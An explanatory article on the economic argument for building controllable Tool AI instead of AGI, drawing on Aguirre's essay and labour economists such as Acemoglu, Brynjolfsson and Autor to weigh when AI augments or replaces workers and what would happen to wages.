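# Augmentation versus replacement: the economic case for forgoing AGI

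## What is the economic case for stopping short of AGI?

The economic case for forgoing artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that the world would lose little if it kept building more limited AI tools but did not build AI able to do most human work without supervision. Supporters say that controllable tools could deliver most of the scientific and economic gains people hope for from AI, and that tools would make human workers more valuable, whereas AGI would replace them. The fullest statement of the argument is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Several labour economists, including the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, recommend something similar for their own reasons.

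### The terms of the debate

AGI here means AI that can do most human work without supervision because it combines high autonomy (it acts without direction), high generality (it can work on almost any subject) and high capability (it does the work well). Researchers have never agreed on a definition, which is partly why Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want their field to drop AGI as a goal.

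Tool AI is AI that lacks at least one of those three properties and stays under meaningful human control. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to check is Tool AI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip compares flights, books one and files the receipt. An agent can still be Tool AI. One that only reorders warehouse stock is autonomous but narrow, and its owner can limit it or switch it off. Forgoing AGI means choosing not to build it, for a time or for good, while continuing to build Tool AI. Aguirre has a delay in mind, "at least for a while".

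Economists often study such questions with a task-based model, which treats each job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A nurse's bundle includes drawing blood, updating records and calming frightened patients. In automation, a machine takes over a task that a person used to do, such as washing dishes. In augmentation, a machine helps a person do a task better or do something new, as a nail gun helps a roofer. Technology can also create tasks that did not exist before and that need people, such as servicing jet engines.

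Automation and augmentation describe what happens to a task, and the effect on the worker is a separate question. An input is a complement to another if having more of it makes the other more valuable. For example, a second oven can make a second baker worth hiring. A substitute can take the place of another input and so lowers demand for it, as a bread machine might do to the baker. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that automation can be equated with substitution, and augmentation with complementarity, only if everything else in the economy stays the same. When automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry ends up hiring more workers.

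A bottleneck is a step that limits total output however fast the other steps become. For example, a restaurant with only one waiter can't serve many more meals by hiring ten more cooks. The labour share is the percentage of national income paid to workers.

### Aguirre's argument

Reduced to its economic core, the essay rests on four premises.

1. Tools can deliver almost everything that people want from AI. In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre points out that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists. What would speed up their fields is better instruments, and "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" is unnecessary.
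2. Tools complement workers. They make experts and institutions more effective, and people stay at the centre of the work.
3. AGI would replace workers. The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is what makes people so effective, so a system with all three could fill a post outright. Aguirre thinks that companies pursue AGI for this very reason, since by automating labour they could capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output.
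4. People can make this choice and hold to it. Aguirre would have governments measure and cap the computation that goes into training and running AI, which he thinks feasible because a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour. The startup Mechanize, by contrast, expects competition to bring full automation anyway.

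These premises are in some tension. On this account, AGI is bad for workers because it can finish a job without a person, but that is also what many employers would pay for. If much of AI's economic value lies in removing the person, tools cannot deliver almost everything people want. Acemoglu, a critic of the race to AGI, told Fortune (2026) that really large productivity gains from automation would take something close to AGI. He is sceptical of forecasts of such gains, but his remark is awkward for Aguirre because it implies that tools could not deliver the largest ones. The claim that tools suffice is easier to defend if "what people want" means cures and better science than if it means very fast growth.

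### Where real systems fall

Aguirre pictures the three properties as overlapping circles. The third, which he calls intelligence, is capability at cognitive tasks. He worries least about systems with only one property. Systems with two have wider uses and higher risks, and he would manage them with great care. He would forbid only systems that combine high levels of all three.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Position |
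|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | Very high | Clearly a tool |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High, at driving | Tool with two properties |
| Chatbot | Low | High | High | Tool with two properties |
| Coding agent of 2026 | High within a project | Moderate and widening | High | Close to the line |
| Personal agent of 2026 | Moderate to high | High | Uneven | Close to the line |

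AlphaFold is easy to classify, and Aguirre lists it as narrow AI, but coding agents are harder. A coding agent of 2026 reads through a body of software, writes changes, runs the tests and fixes what fails, with a person checking in occasionally. Aguirre's classification puts "competent but narrow and controllable agents" under Tool AI, which seems to cover it. Yet he also suggests that o3, an OpenAI model from around the time of the essay, was possibly at expert level in programming and mathematics once developers had given it the right supporting software, and he labels that grade partial AGI. Today's coding agents run on much stronger models. They are also more general than their name implies, since they can do a good deal of other office work by writing code, from analysing data to filling in forms.

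A personal agent browses the web, sends email and buys things through accounts that its user has connected. It covers more subjects than a coding agent but does less demanding work in each. Such a product differs from an employee mainly in reliability. Aguirre explains in a footnote that probabilities multiply, so an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about half the time (0.97 to the 20th power is 0.54). The same calculation gives even odds of success over about 69 steps at 99% reliability, and over nearly 700 steps at 99.9%. Every toolmaker wants fewer errors, and fewer errors let the user leave the agent unsupervised for longer. Ordinary improvements to a tool therefore tend to make it more autonomous, whether or not anyone set out to build AGI.

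Autonomy doesn't require a new kind of model either. Aguirre notes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers", software that lets a model take actions and receive the results. He put a 90% chance on human-level AI agency coming from known techniques of this sort. If he is right, a company that sells only a chatbot has already done most of the work of building an agent, and its customers can do the rest.

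The economic case also requires drawing the line lower than Aguirre does, at AI that can do most human work without supervision. He defines "full" AGI as performing roughly all intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, and in his chapter on alternatives he counts general systems "at human but not superhuman level" among the useful things that would remain. That line may be right for somebody worried about losing control of AI, but it looks too high for somebody worried about jobs. An AI only as able and independent as an average office worker would fall well short of full AGI and could still compete for most office jobs.

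### What would stay on the market

By that standard no company yet sells AGI, so forgoing it would not in itself take AlphaFold, driverless cars, chatbots or any other existing product off the market. The losses would be to future products and to the investments companies are making now because they expect to sell them.

Agents are the difficult category because people already pay for them. Whether they would still be allowed depends on what "meaningful human control" means, and *Keep the Future Human* sets two requirements for it. People must be closely involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it, and wherever the system acts by itself, a guarantee must limit its scope. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that number. He also says that general AI, as developers now make it, is unpredictable in practice and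 even in principle. A strict reading of his standard would therefore bar today's general-purpose agents until somebody could supply the number. A looser reading would allow most of them, because a programmer can review the code an agent writes before using it, and a personal agent can have a spending limit and ask before it buys. The two readings imply very different economic costs, and people who say that tools would be enough do not always make clear which they mean.

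Aguirre judged in the March 2025 essay that tools were "probably manageable" as long as they stayed comparable in power to the best systems of the day. Developers have since gone well past that level. Imposing a cap there now would mean withdrawing products that businesses depend on, rather than holding back new releases as it would have in 2025.

### What Aguirre concedes

In the essay's summary, Aguirre says that tools would make experts more effective "rather than replacing them", but he is more guarded in the chapter on alternatives. If the world forgoes AGI, he writes, AI agents will replace many fewer jobs wholesale, but "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years." He reasons from earlier technologies. Automation made goods cheaper, and some workers stayed on, generally with more skill and better pay, while the labour of others lost value. He finds it hard to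 predict which sectors will need more people and which fewer. To prevent widespread hardship, he proposes some form of universal basic income or assets, along with efforts to shift the culture towards rewarding work that is hard to automate.

This considerably weakens the premise that tools make workers in general more valuable. It still leaves the narrower claim that tools would displace fewer people than AGI, and more slowly. That could matter a great deal, since a worker with ten years to retrain is better off than one with ten months. But someone whose job goes to a colleague with a good AI tool is still out of work.

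Aguirre also accepts that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that the world can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely. The strength of that answer depends on the length of the delay, since waiting thirty extra years for a cancer drug is much worse than waiting one.

### Where the idea came from

The goal of building machines that extend people's abilities instead of imitating them is older than the current debate about AGI. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, trace it to the field of human-computer interaction, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned in 2022 of a "Turing Trap", in which AI built to imitate people erodes their bargaining power. The stronger claim, that augmenting people would be enough and the world could do without AGI, comes more from people worried about catastrophe.

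In a 2023 online forum post, *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, Karl von Wendt argued for developing only narrow AI. He thought AlphaFold was more valuable to humanity than the language models then attracting so much attention, and expected networks of specialised systems, working with people, to achieve "almost anything". He admitted that an aligned superintelligence could do more, and that building many separate systems might cost more than building one that improved itself. Von Wendt later welcomed Aguirre's essay as making similar arguments, but Aguirre would allow a wider range of systems. He accepts general-purpose models as long as they are not also highly autonomous and superhuman, which covers most of what people now use AI for. He also favours combining tools into larger systems that would be both general and very capable, with people in control of the whole. Von Wendt had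 listed combinations of narrow systems among the dangers, because together they might behave like an AGI. Broadening the definition of a tool makes it more plausible that tools would be enough, but also makes it harder to say which systems count as tools.

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, turned the proposal into a scenario. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it with help from thirteen contributors, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. It describes a world in 2035 with powerful AI that has limited agency, and *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction. Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a tool-AI future, "at least for the near term". A project member commented under the announcement that people saw it as mostly an interim solution and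 might have reacted differently to a permanent one. Another reader reported that only one of 39 votes in a survey on the same forum went to banning agents, though the question implied a permanent ban. The scenario also includes public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens, which suggests that Petrini and Erkers did not expect wages alone to spread the gains.

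Aguirre returned to the subject in May 2026 with a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, the series contrasts purpose-built tools under human control with the races to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their work and build superintelligence. Liability is again one of the main measures it proposes, along with limits on access and international cooperation.

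Labour economists were meanwhile reaching much the same recommendation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI's potential to extend human judgement and enable new tasks is underused. They blame market failures, including the incentives of firms and developers and what they call a pervasive pro-automation ideology. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, a version of their argument for a wider audience, distinguishes technologies that create new tasks, which raise the value of the expertise those tasks require, from other kinds, which can raise or lower the value of human skill. A tool that only speeds up existing work therefore does not necessarily benefit the people who do it. A comment in *Nature* on 21 August 2026 likewise urged "pro-worker" AI in place of AGI.

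Aguirre and Acemoglu agree on what to build but hold nearly opposite views of the technology. Aguirre thinks AGI is close and wants governments to stop it. Acemoglu argues in *Do we need to redirect AI* (2026), a set of slides for the World Bank, that AGI would be the natural path if machine intelligence were just like human intelligence. Because it is not, he reasons, people and machines are more likely to be complements than substitutes. At a panel reported by MIT Sloan, he called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because of the attention it diverts. On this view, giving up AGI loses little because pursuing it is a poor investment. Somebody who shares Aguirre's forecast cannot use that argument. If AGI is near and would work, giving it up means losing real benefits, and the case for doing so has to rest on what tools can do.

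### Apart from the safety case

Most people who want to forgo AGI are mainly afraid of it. Von Wendt's post rests mostly on the danger that nobody could control a self-improving system, and Aguirre devotes far more of his essay to catastrophe than to wages. The economic argument is separate, since someone who thinks AGI is perfectly controllable could still oppose it for what it would do to workers. If AGI carries a large risk of disaster, forgoing it could be wise even at enormous economic cost, so the claim that "tools can deliver almost everything" need not be true. Without that risk, the case for forgoing AGI depends heavily on that claim.

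So the premises are worth testing on economic grounds alone, and each could fail independently. Tools may not be enough if the largest gains in science or output come from AI working without human involvement. The claim that tools complement workers can be tested by checking whether pay and employment hold up where tools have spread. The claim that AGI would replace workers needs testing too, even if it sounds true by definition, because a machine's ability to do every job does not determine what people would earn alongside it. The choice to stop short of AGI also has to last while increasingly reliable agents are already on sale.

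## When does AI make human work more valuable, and when less?

Aguirre's claim that tools make workers more valuable is about the demand for labour, which economists commonly analyse with the task-based model. In this model, the same machine can raise or lower the demand for workers, depending on how many of their tasks it takes over, how much cheaper it makes the product, and whether it creates new tasks for people.

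### How automation and new tasks add up

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat these as separate effects. In the simplest version of the model, every task in the economy stands in a row, with machines doing the tasks at one end and people doing the rest. If each task takes an equal slice of all spending, the labour share is just the fraction of tasks that people do, so:

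total wages = (fraction of tasks done by people) × (total output)

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and earn the same share of output. If output is worth $100 billion, wages come to $60 billion. Then firms automate six more tasks. People's share falls to 54%, and if output stayed the same, wages would fall by a tenth. This is the displacement effect. But firms automated those tasks because machines were cheaper, so the economy can produce more than before, and some of the extra spending goes to the 54 tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Output would have to grow by about 11% to bring wages back to $60 billion. If it grows by only 5%, wages are $56.7 billion.

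New tasks counter automation through what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Suppose four new tasks that only people can do replace four obsolete ones that machines used to do, so that people now do 58% of tasks. If output has meanwhile reached $107 billion, wages are $62 billion, more than at the start. In this model, new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, while automation lowers the labour share and can either raise or lower wages.

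Automation that saves little money can be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot. If a self-checkout till does $20 of a cashier's work for $19, cashiers lose $20 in wages and the shop saves $1. Economists call this so-so automation. If the till did the same work for $1, cashiers would lose the same wages, but the shop would save $19, which could lower prices and pay for other people's labour.

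Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Acemoglu and colleagues report that between 1981 and 2016 labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%, and its share of national income from 58% to 52%. Yet the labour share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite plenty of automation, and it is higher in rich countries than in poor ones that automate less. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mostly to new tasks. They cite an estimate that more than 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

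The new tasks don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation in the United States affected production and clerical jobs most, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education. Many people can therefore end up worse off even when labour's share of income holds steady.

### One job, half automated

Suppose 1,000 people prepare tax returns for $200 per return, and a free AI tool halves the time each return takes. Each preparer can now finish twice as many returns. If competition forces preparers to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $100.

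The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Each worker produces twice as much, so the number of workers is multiplied by 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Returns sold | Factor for employment | Preparers, starting from 1,000 |
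|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 | About 710 |
| 1 | Twice as many | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Four times as many | 2 | 2,000 |

The tool is the same in every row. It makes each preparer twice as productive, which most people would call augmentation, but it still removes almost three jobs in ten if customers don't want many more tax returns. They probably don't, since a household files once a year. In air travel, by contrast, jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose (Brynjolfsson, 2022, *The Turing Trap*).

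The example makes some assumptions that favour workers. It treats wages as the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a return and rent and insurance make up the rest, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter, to $150. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 78% and employment falls by 11%, whereas under the simple formula employment doubles. The example also assumes that firms pass their savings on to customers. If a firm has no competitors and keeps the price at $200, sales don't change and half the jobs go.

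The elasticity of demand also matters more as the AI improves. An AI that removes nine-tenths of the hours needed per unit of output multiplies employment by 10^(e−1), where e is that elasticity. Employment falls to 32% of its earlier level if e is 0.5 and grows tenfold if e is 2, though I would not rely much on the tenfold figure.

Demand rarely stays that responsive while the price falls by 90%, because customers run out of uses for the product. Once AI takes over the last tenth of the hours, employment in the job drops to zero, however responsive demand is.

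### When the remaining human step is scarce

So far, new preparers could join at the going wage, so the number of jobs changed rather than the wage. Suppose instead that AI does the drafting, which is half the job, and the other half is a review that requires a licence, which takes years to earn. The same 1,000 licensed people now complete twice as many returns, and the number they can review limits the total.

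To sell twice as many returns, they have to cut the price by a factor of 2^(1/e). Revenue per worker is therefore multiplied by 2 ÷ 2^(1/e), or 2^(1−1/e). Pay rises by 41% if the elasticity is 2, and halves if it is 0.5. Leaving one step to humans can thus raise their pay, but only if customers buy a lot more when the price falls and few people can do that step. If anyone could learn to review returns in one morning, newcomers would take up the work until pay was back at the going rate.

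Bottlenecks of this kind are common, because most jobs include some tasks that are much harder for machines than others. Brynjolfsson notes that a radiologist's job includes 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study predates chatbots and agents, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

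A bottleneck also lasts only until somebody automates it. In the Industrial Revolution, new spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers. Then factories mechanised weaving. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount, and the mills mostly hired children and unmarried women for badly paid, low-skilled work.

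### Five kinds of technology

Scarcity is also central to how Acemoglu and colleagues classify technologies. They define expertise as the know-how for a particular task, and it pays well only if the task is worth doing and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions. In the United States, a guard earns about $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000, mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in three days or less.

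They sort technologies into five categories, taking most of their examples from the electrician's trade.

| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
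| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

A better cable stripper, like the tax software, could raise or lower the value of an installer's work, because the price of an installation may fall faster than the number of installations grows. The oximeter, a small device that reads blood oxygen, lets a medical technician do a job that used to require one person to draw blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician benefits, but the others lose some of their scarcity value unless they can move on to harder cases.

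Acemoglu and colleagues call only task-creating technology "unambiguously pro-worker", because it raises demand for expertise without undercutting existing experts. Computer networks, for example, required electricians to plan and maintain systems that nobody had installed before, so no incumbents were already doing that work.

The adverb is too strong. New products compete with old ones. Jet airliners created skilled work for pilots and mechanics, but they also took passengers from ocean liners and work from their crews. New tasks can also pay badly. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where the necessary skills were already common. They regard this as closer to more work than to new work. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of 2026 research by Autor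 and three colleagues, likewise attributes the higher pay in new work to the scarcity of the expertise it requires. So the category is reliably good for workers only if it excludes new tasks that almost anyone can do.

Their most useful illustration for the AGI debate is three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first, the Automator, guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through inspections and repairs. The second, the Assistant, helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults and handles their paperwork. The third, Liftoff, trains them to work on spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers. Mechanics would earn less with the Automator even if airlines hired more of them, since airlines would no longer need to pay for their training. The Assistant is better, but it might help novices compete with veterans. Only Liftoff passes the test outright, though all three would count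 as Tool AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues are still optimistic about AI, largely because it makes mistakes. They argue that an automated system must be nearly flawless before people will let it perform surgery or manage savings unsupervised, whereas an assistant, like a stethoscope, can be useful even if it is fallible. This is a good reason to expect people and AI to work together, but only while AI remains unreliable.

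### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's warning against human-like AI, which he calls the Turing Trap, is the best-known argument for augmentation. The name comes from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that workers who lose economic bargaining power also lose political power. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely, but people whose labour nobody needed would be poorly placed to insist on it. The trap is an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their situation.

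Part of his reasoning is that an employer can't take what an experienced worker knows and transfer it to somebody else, which gives the worker some leverage. Once that knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner can copy it, sell it and concentrate it.

He also claims that augmenting people to create something new ultimately yields more value than automating what they already do. In his thought experiment, the mythical inventor Daedalus builds machines 3,500 years ago that do every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making clay pots and burning incense for the sick. The Greeks get unlimited pots and a life of leisure, but their health and living standards remain far below ours. Most of the value that economies have created since then comes from goods that did not exist in ancient Greece.

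The thought experiment does not establish this claim, which would support forgoing AGI because it would mean that tools are worth more than the AGI given up. It compares automating a fixed list of ancient tasks with 3,500 years of invention. That is good evidence that new goods are worth more than cheap old ones, but it does not show whether people have to take part in making the new goods. An AI that discovered a new antibiotic by itself would be automating research and creating something new at the same time.

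The growth in median wages since 1820 doesn't show how much augmentation and automation each contributed. Brynjolfsson takes the more than tenfold rise as a sign that augmentation has mattered far more. But farming, weaving and bookkeeping were also mechanised over those two centuries, and in the task-based model automation can raise wages too, through the productivity effect.

Brynjolfsson does not conclude that the world should stop short of AGI, and he says explicitly that the answer is not to slow technology down. He wants to remove the incentives that favour automation, such as a US tax code whose top federal rate in 2021 was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He writes that AGI, taken literally, would combine every type of human, animal and machine intelligence, and so would not be human-like. His point about bargaining power applies quite well to AGI, but his point about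 value does not.

### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that the contrast between automating and augmenting is misleading. In its model, a firm needs equal amounts of two tasks, one that takes a rare skill and one that anyone can do. Splitting the job between two people is inefficient, so the firm hires only skilled workers, who do both tasks, and everyone else works elsewhere for less. The paper then adds an AI that does the skilled task.

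In a hypothetical example that fits Agrawal and colleagues' conditions, there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one. The skilled worker produces one unit a day and can earn up to 1, while the others earn 0.6 each elsewhere, so total pay can reach 2.2. With the AI, any of them can spend the whole day on the second task and produce 0.9 after deducting the AI's cost. If workers receive all of this, the skilled worker's pay falls from 1 to 0.9, the other two go from 0.6 to 0.9, and total pay rises to 2.7. Although the developers set out to imitate an expert, two-thirds of the workers are better off, an outcome Agrawal and colleagues call a Turing Transformation.

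If everyone in the economy is an expert, the same machine can only reduce pay, from 1 to 0.9, which is Brynjolfsson's trap. Firms might not adopt the machine, but the threat of adopting it would weaken the experts when they bargain over wages.

The more optimistic result depends on favourable assumptions. In the numbers above, the firm's output rises from 1 to 4.5 without any fall in the price, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary market. Workers also receive all the gains, though Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep them. Most importantly for the question of AGI, the AI can do only the first task, and the unskilled workers gain because the firm still needs them for the second.

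Still, there are real cases like this. London taxi drivers typically spent three or four years memorising the city's streets, until phones began to offer the same knowledge free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, and anyone with a car could compete. Agrawal and colleagues say the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and that more than ten times as many people drove for Uber when they wrote. They expect a similar change in medicine if AI takes over diagnosis. It would hurt some of America's 760,000 physicians and surgeons, and could open better-paid work to its 3 million registered nurses.

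Acemoglu and colleagues give much the same account of ride-hailing but don't call it pro-worker, because it made drivers' expertise less valuable. They accept that the new drivers now vastly outnumber the old ones. The disagreement is mainly about how to weigh a loss to a few skilled people against an opportunity for many others.

Augmentation can also hurt some workers. Computers and the internet do things that no person can do unaided, so they count as augmenting technologies by the usual definition. Agrawal and colleagues point out that they mainly benefited well-educated workers and that computers reduced the number of middle-wage jobs. They admit that people could also call much of this automation, which supports their point that classifying a technology as augmentation or automation doesn't determine who gains.

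### Can a skill become both common and valuable?

Joshua Gans, one of the three economists behind that model, later wrote an irritated response to Acemoglu and colleagues' "Building pro-worker artificial intelligence". The paper defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans finds this paradoxical, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that expands what many workers can do makes it less scarce.

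He compares such tools to schools. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly. Mass education ended their advantage, but people did not conclude that education was bad for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer, since they call expertise-levelling tools ambiguous rather than harmful, and literacy did have both winners and losers. But using their test to decide what to build is still a problem, because a government that backed only unambiguously pro-worker inventions would have had doubts about teaching everyone to read.

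Gans also objects that nobody can reliably predict which category a tool will fall into. Acemoglu and colleagues expect an AI teaching aid to make teachers more effective and perhaps lead schools to hire more of them. Gans hopes so too, but notes that it might also let more people teach well, which would make it a levelling technology. The effect depends on how schools use the aid, which the developer can't predict from its design.

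This matters for any plan to allow AI systems that complement workers and forbid those that substitute for them. Aguirre's three properties avoid the difficulty, since an evaluator can at least try to measure them before release. But his classification doesn't show whether a permitted system will raise anyone's pay.

### Which tasks the machine removes

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer a more usable test based on the tasks that remain after automation. They assume that a worker must be able to do every unautomated task in a job. If a machine removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

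For example, computers changed the office jobs of accounting clerks and inventory clerks at about the same time. They took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with problems that required judgement. From inventory clerks they took over the more skilled work, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and left counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation in the United States | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
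|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether this held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its wording was, reasoning that people use technical terms when plain words would take too long. Relative to other occupations, those that lost easy tasks tended to rise in pay and shrink in employment, while those that lost hard tasks tended to do the reverse.

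The measure is clever but rough. Among managers, a higher expertise score went with lower pay, apparently because official descriptions of executive work are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Accounting clerks may instead have lost jobs because businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as in the tax example with an elasticity of 0.5. Autor and Thompson exclude this explanation by assuming an elasticity above 1 in their model, though they accept that it is plausible.

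Even so, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about AI tools, because many of them are best at the expert part of a job. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them retyping, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which could do some of the writing. AI that diagnoses, drafts or writes code likewise does work that professionals spent years learning to do. If the remaining work is easier, Autor and Thompson's account implies that more people will enter the occupation and pay will fall. That might be good for patients, clients and people who could never afford the training, but it is hard to argue that it makes the experts more valuable.

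### Does "tool" imply "complement"?

An AI system can be a tool without making human work more valuable. A driverless car is a tool in Aguirre's scheme, but it is a complete substitute for a taxi driver. The Automator for aircraft mechanics keeps a person involved at every step and still lowers that person's pay. A system counts as a tool because of what it can do and who controls it, but it complements a worker only if it makes an extra hour of that worker's labor worth more. That effect can differ between a novice and a veteran in the same hangar.

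A rule that keeps people in control guarantees work for some of them, but there may not be many such jobs. If the law requires a qualified person to approve each decision, the people who qualify become a bottleneck and may be well paid for it. But if one person can supervise twenty robot taxis, the other nineteen drivers need different work unless the number of rides grows twentyfold.

Forgoing AGI would leave some necessary steps of the work to people, which gives AI tools a chance to raise workers' pay but doesn't guarantee it. Whether pay rises depends on how scarce the remaining skills are and how much more of the product people want, and limiting AI's autonomy or generality does not control either factor.

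## What happens to pay if machines can do every job?

If AGI could do every job, employers would still compare the cost of running it with the cost of employing people. Economists who have modelled AGI broadly agree that its running cost would limit wages, but they disagree about how high that limit would be and whether workers would be better off than they are today.

### The wage ceiling

If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work equally well for c dollars of computing, no employer will pay that person much more than c dollars an hour. A firm might pay a little extra for someone it trusts, or to avoid the trouble of switching, but competitors that use the machine will have lower costs.

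Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour. At first, an AI that can do the whole job needs $160 of computing to replace an hour of that work, and the cost halves every year.

| Year | Cost of computing per hour of work replaced (c) | Most a bookkeeper can earn per hour | Full-time pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 | $40 | $80,000 |
| 1 | $80 | $40 | $80,000 |
| 2 | $40 | $40 | $80,000 |
| 3 | $20 | $20 | $40,000 |
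| 4 | $10 | $10 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $5 | $5 | $10,000 |

The bookkeeper's pay doesn't change for two years, even as the machine's cost falls by three-quarters. After that, pay halves every year. So steady wages while AI still costs more than people are poor evidence of what will happen to them later. If the machine's cost falls by only 20% a year, pay holds for about six years and then takes about three years to halve.

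The dollars in the table have constant purchasing power. If AI made food, housing and everything else cheaper as fast as it made bookkeeping cheaper, a bookkeeper's wage could fall in cash terms and still buy as much as before. The bookkeeper could also change jobs. But once AI can do every job, the cost of using AI limits pay in each one, so the best a worker can hope for is the job, among those they can do, where using AI costs the most.

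The ceiling on pay doesn't apply where a tool leaves a step to a person and employers can't buy a machine that does that step.

### The comparative-advantage reply

The best-known reply is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything.

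Suppose a unit of computing can earn $400 an hour designing drugs, or can do eight hours' worth of human bookkeeping in the same time. Moving it to bookkeeping means giving up $400 of drug design, or $50 for each hour of human work it replaces. A human bookkeeper who asks for $40 an hour is cheaper, even though the machine is eight times as fast. Econlib, an economics website, gives a similar example in which a radiologist should keep advising patients and coordinating with other doctors, because the computing needed for that could be used to read thousands of scans instead.

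This is a good argument that people would still have work while computing is scarce. But their pay could still fall, because the $50 in the example is c, which depends on what the computing could earn elsewhere. Suppose firms build so many data centres that the best drug projects have all the computing they need, and one more unit would earn only $40 an hour. Then c is $5. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping and can find a job, but for no more than $5 an hour. The radiologist's advantage also shrinks once there are no unread scans left.

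The ceiling can also rise. If better AI made a unit of computing worth $800 an hour in drug design, without making it any faster at bookkeeping, c would be $100. High pay therefore requires the value of computing in its best uses to keep up with both the growing supply of computing and the falling amount needed to replace a worker. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he explained that he had argued only that such jobs were possible however good AI gets.

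Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) considered how likely wages are to fall that low. His personal guess was a one-in-three chance within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He distinguished wages from welfare, since people could also live on dividends, government support or charity.

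### How wages could rise and then collapse

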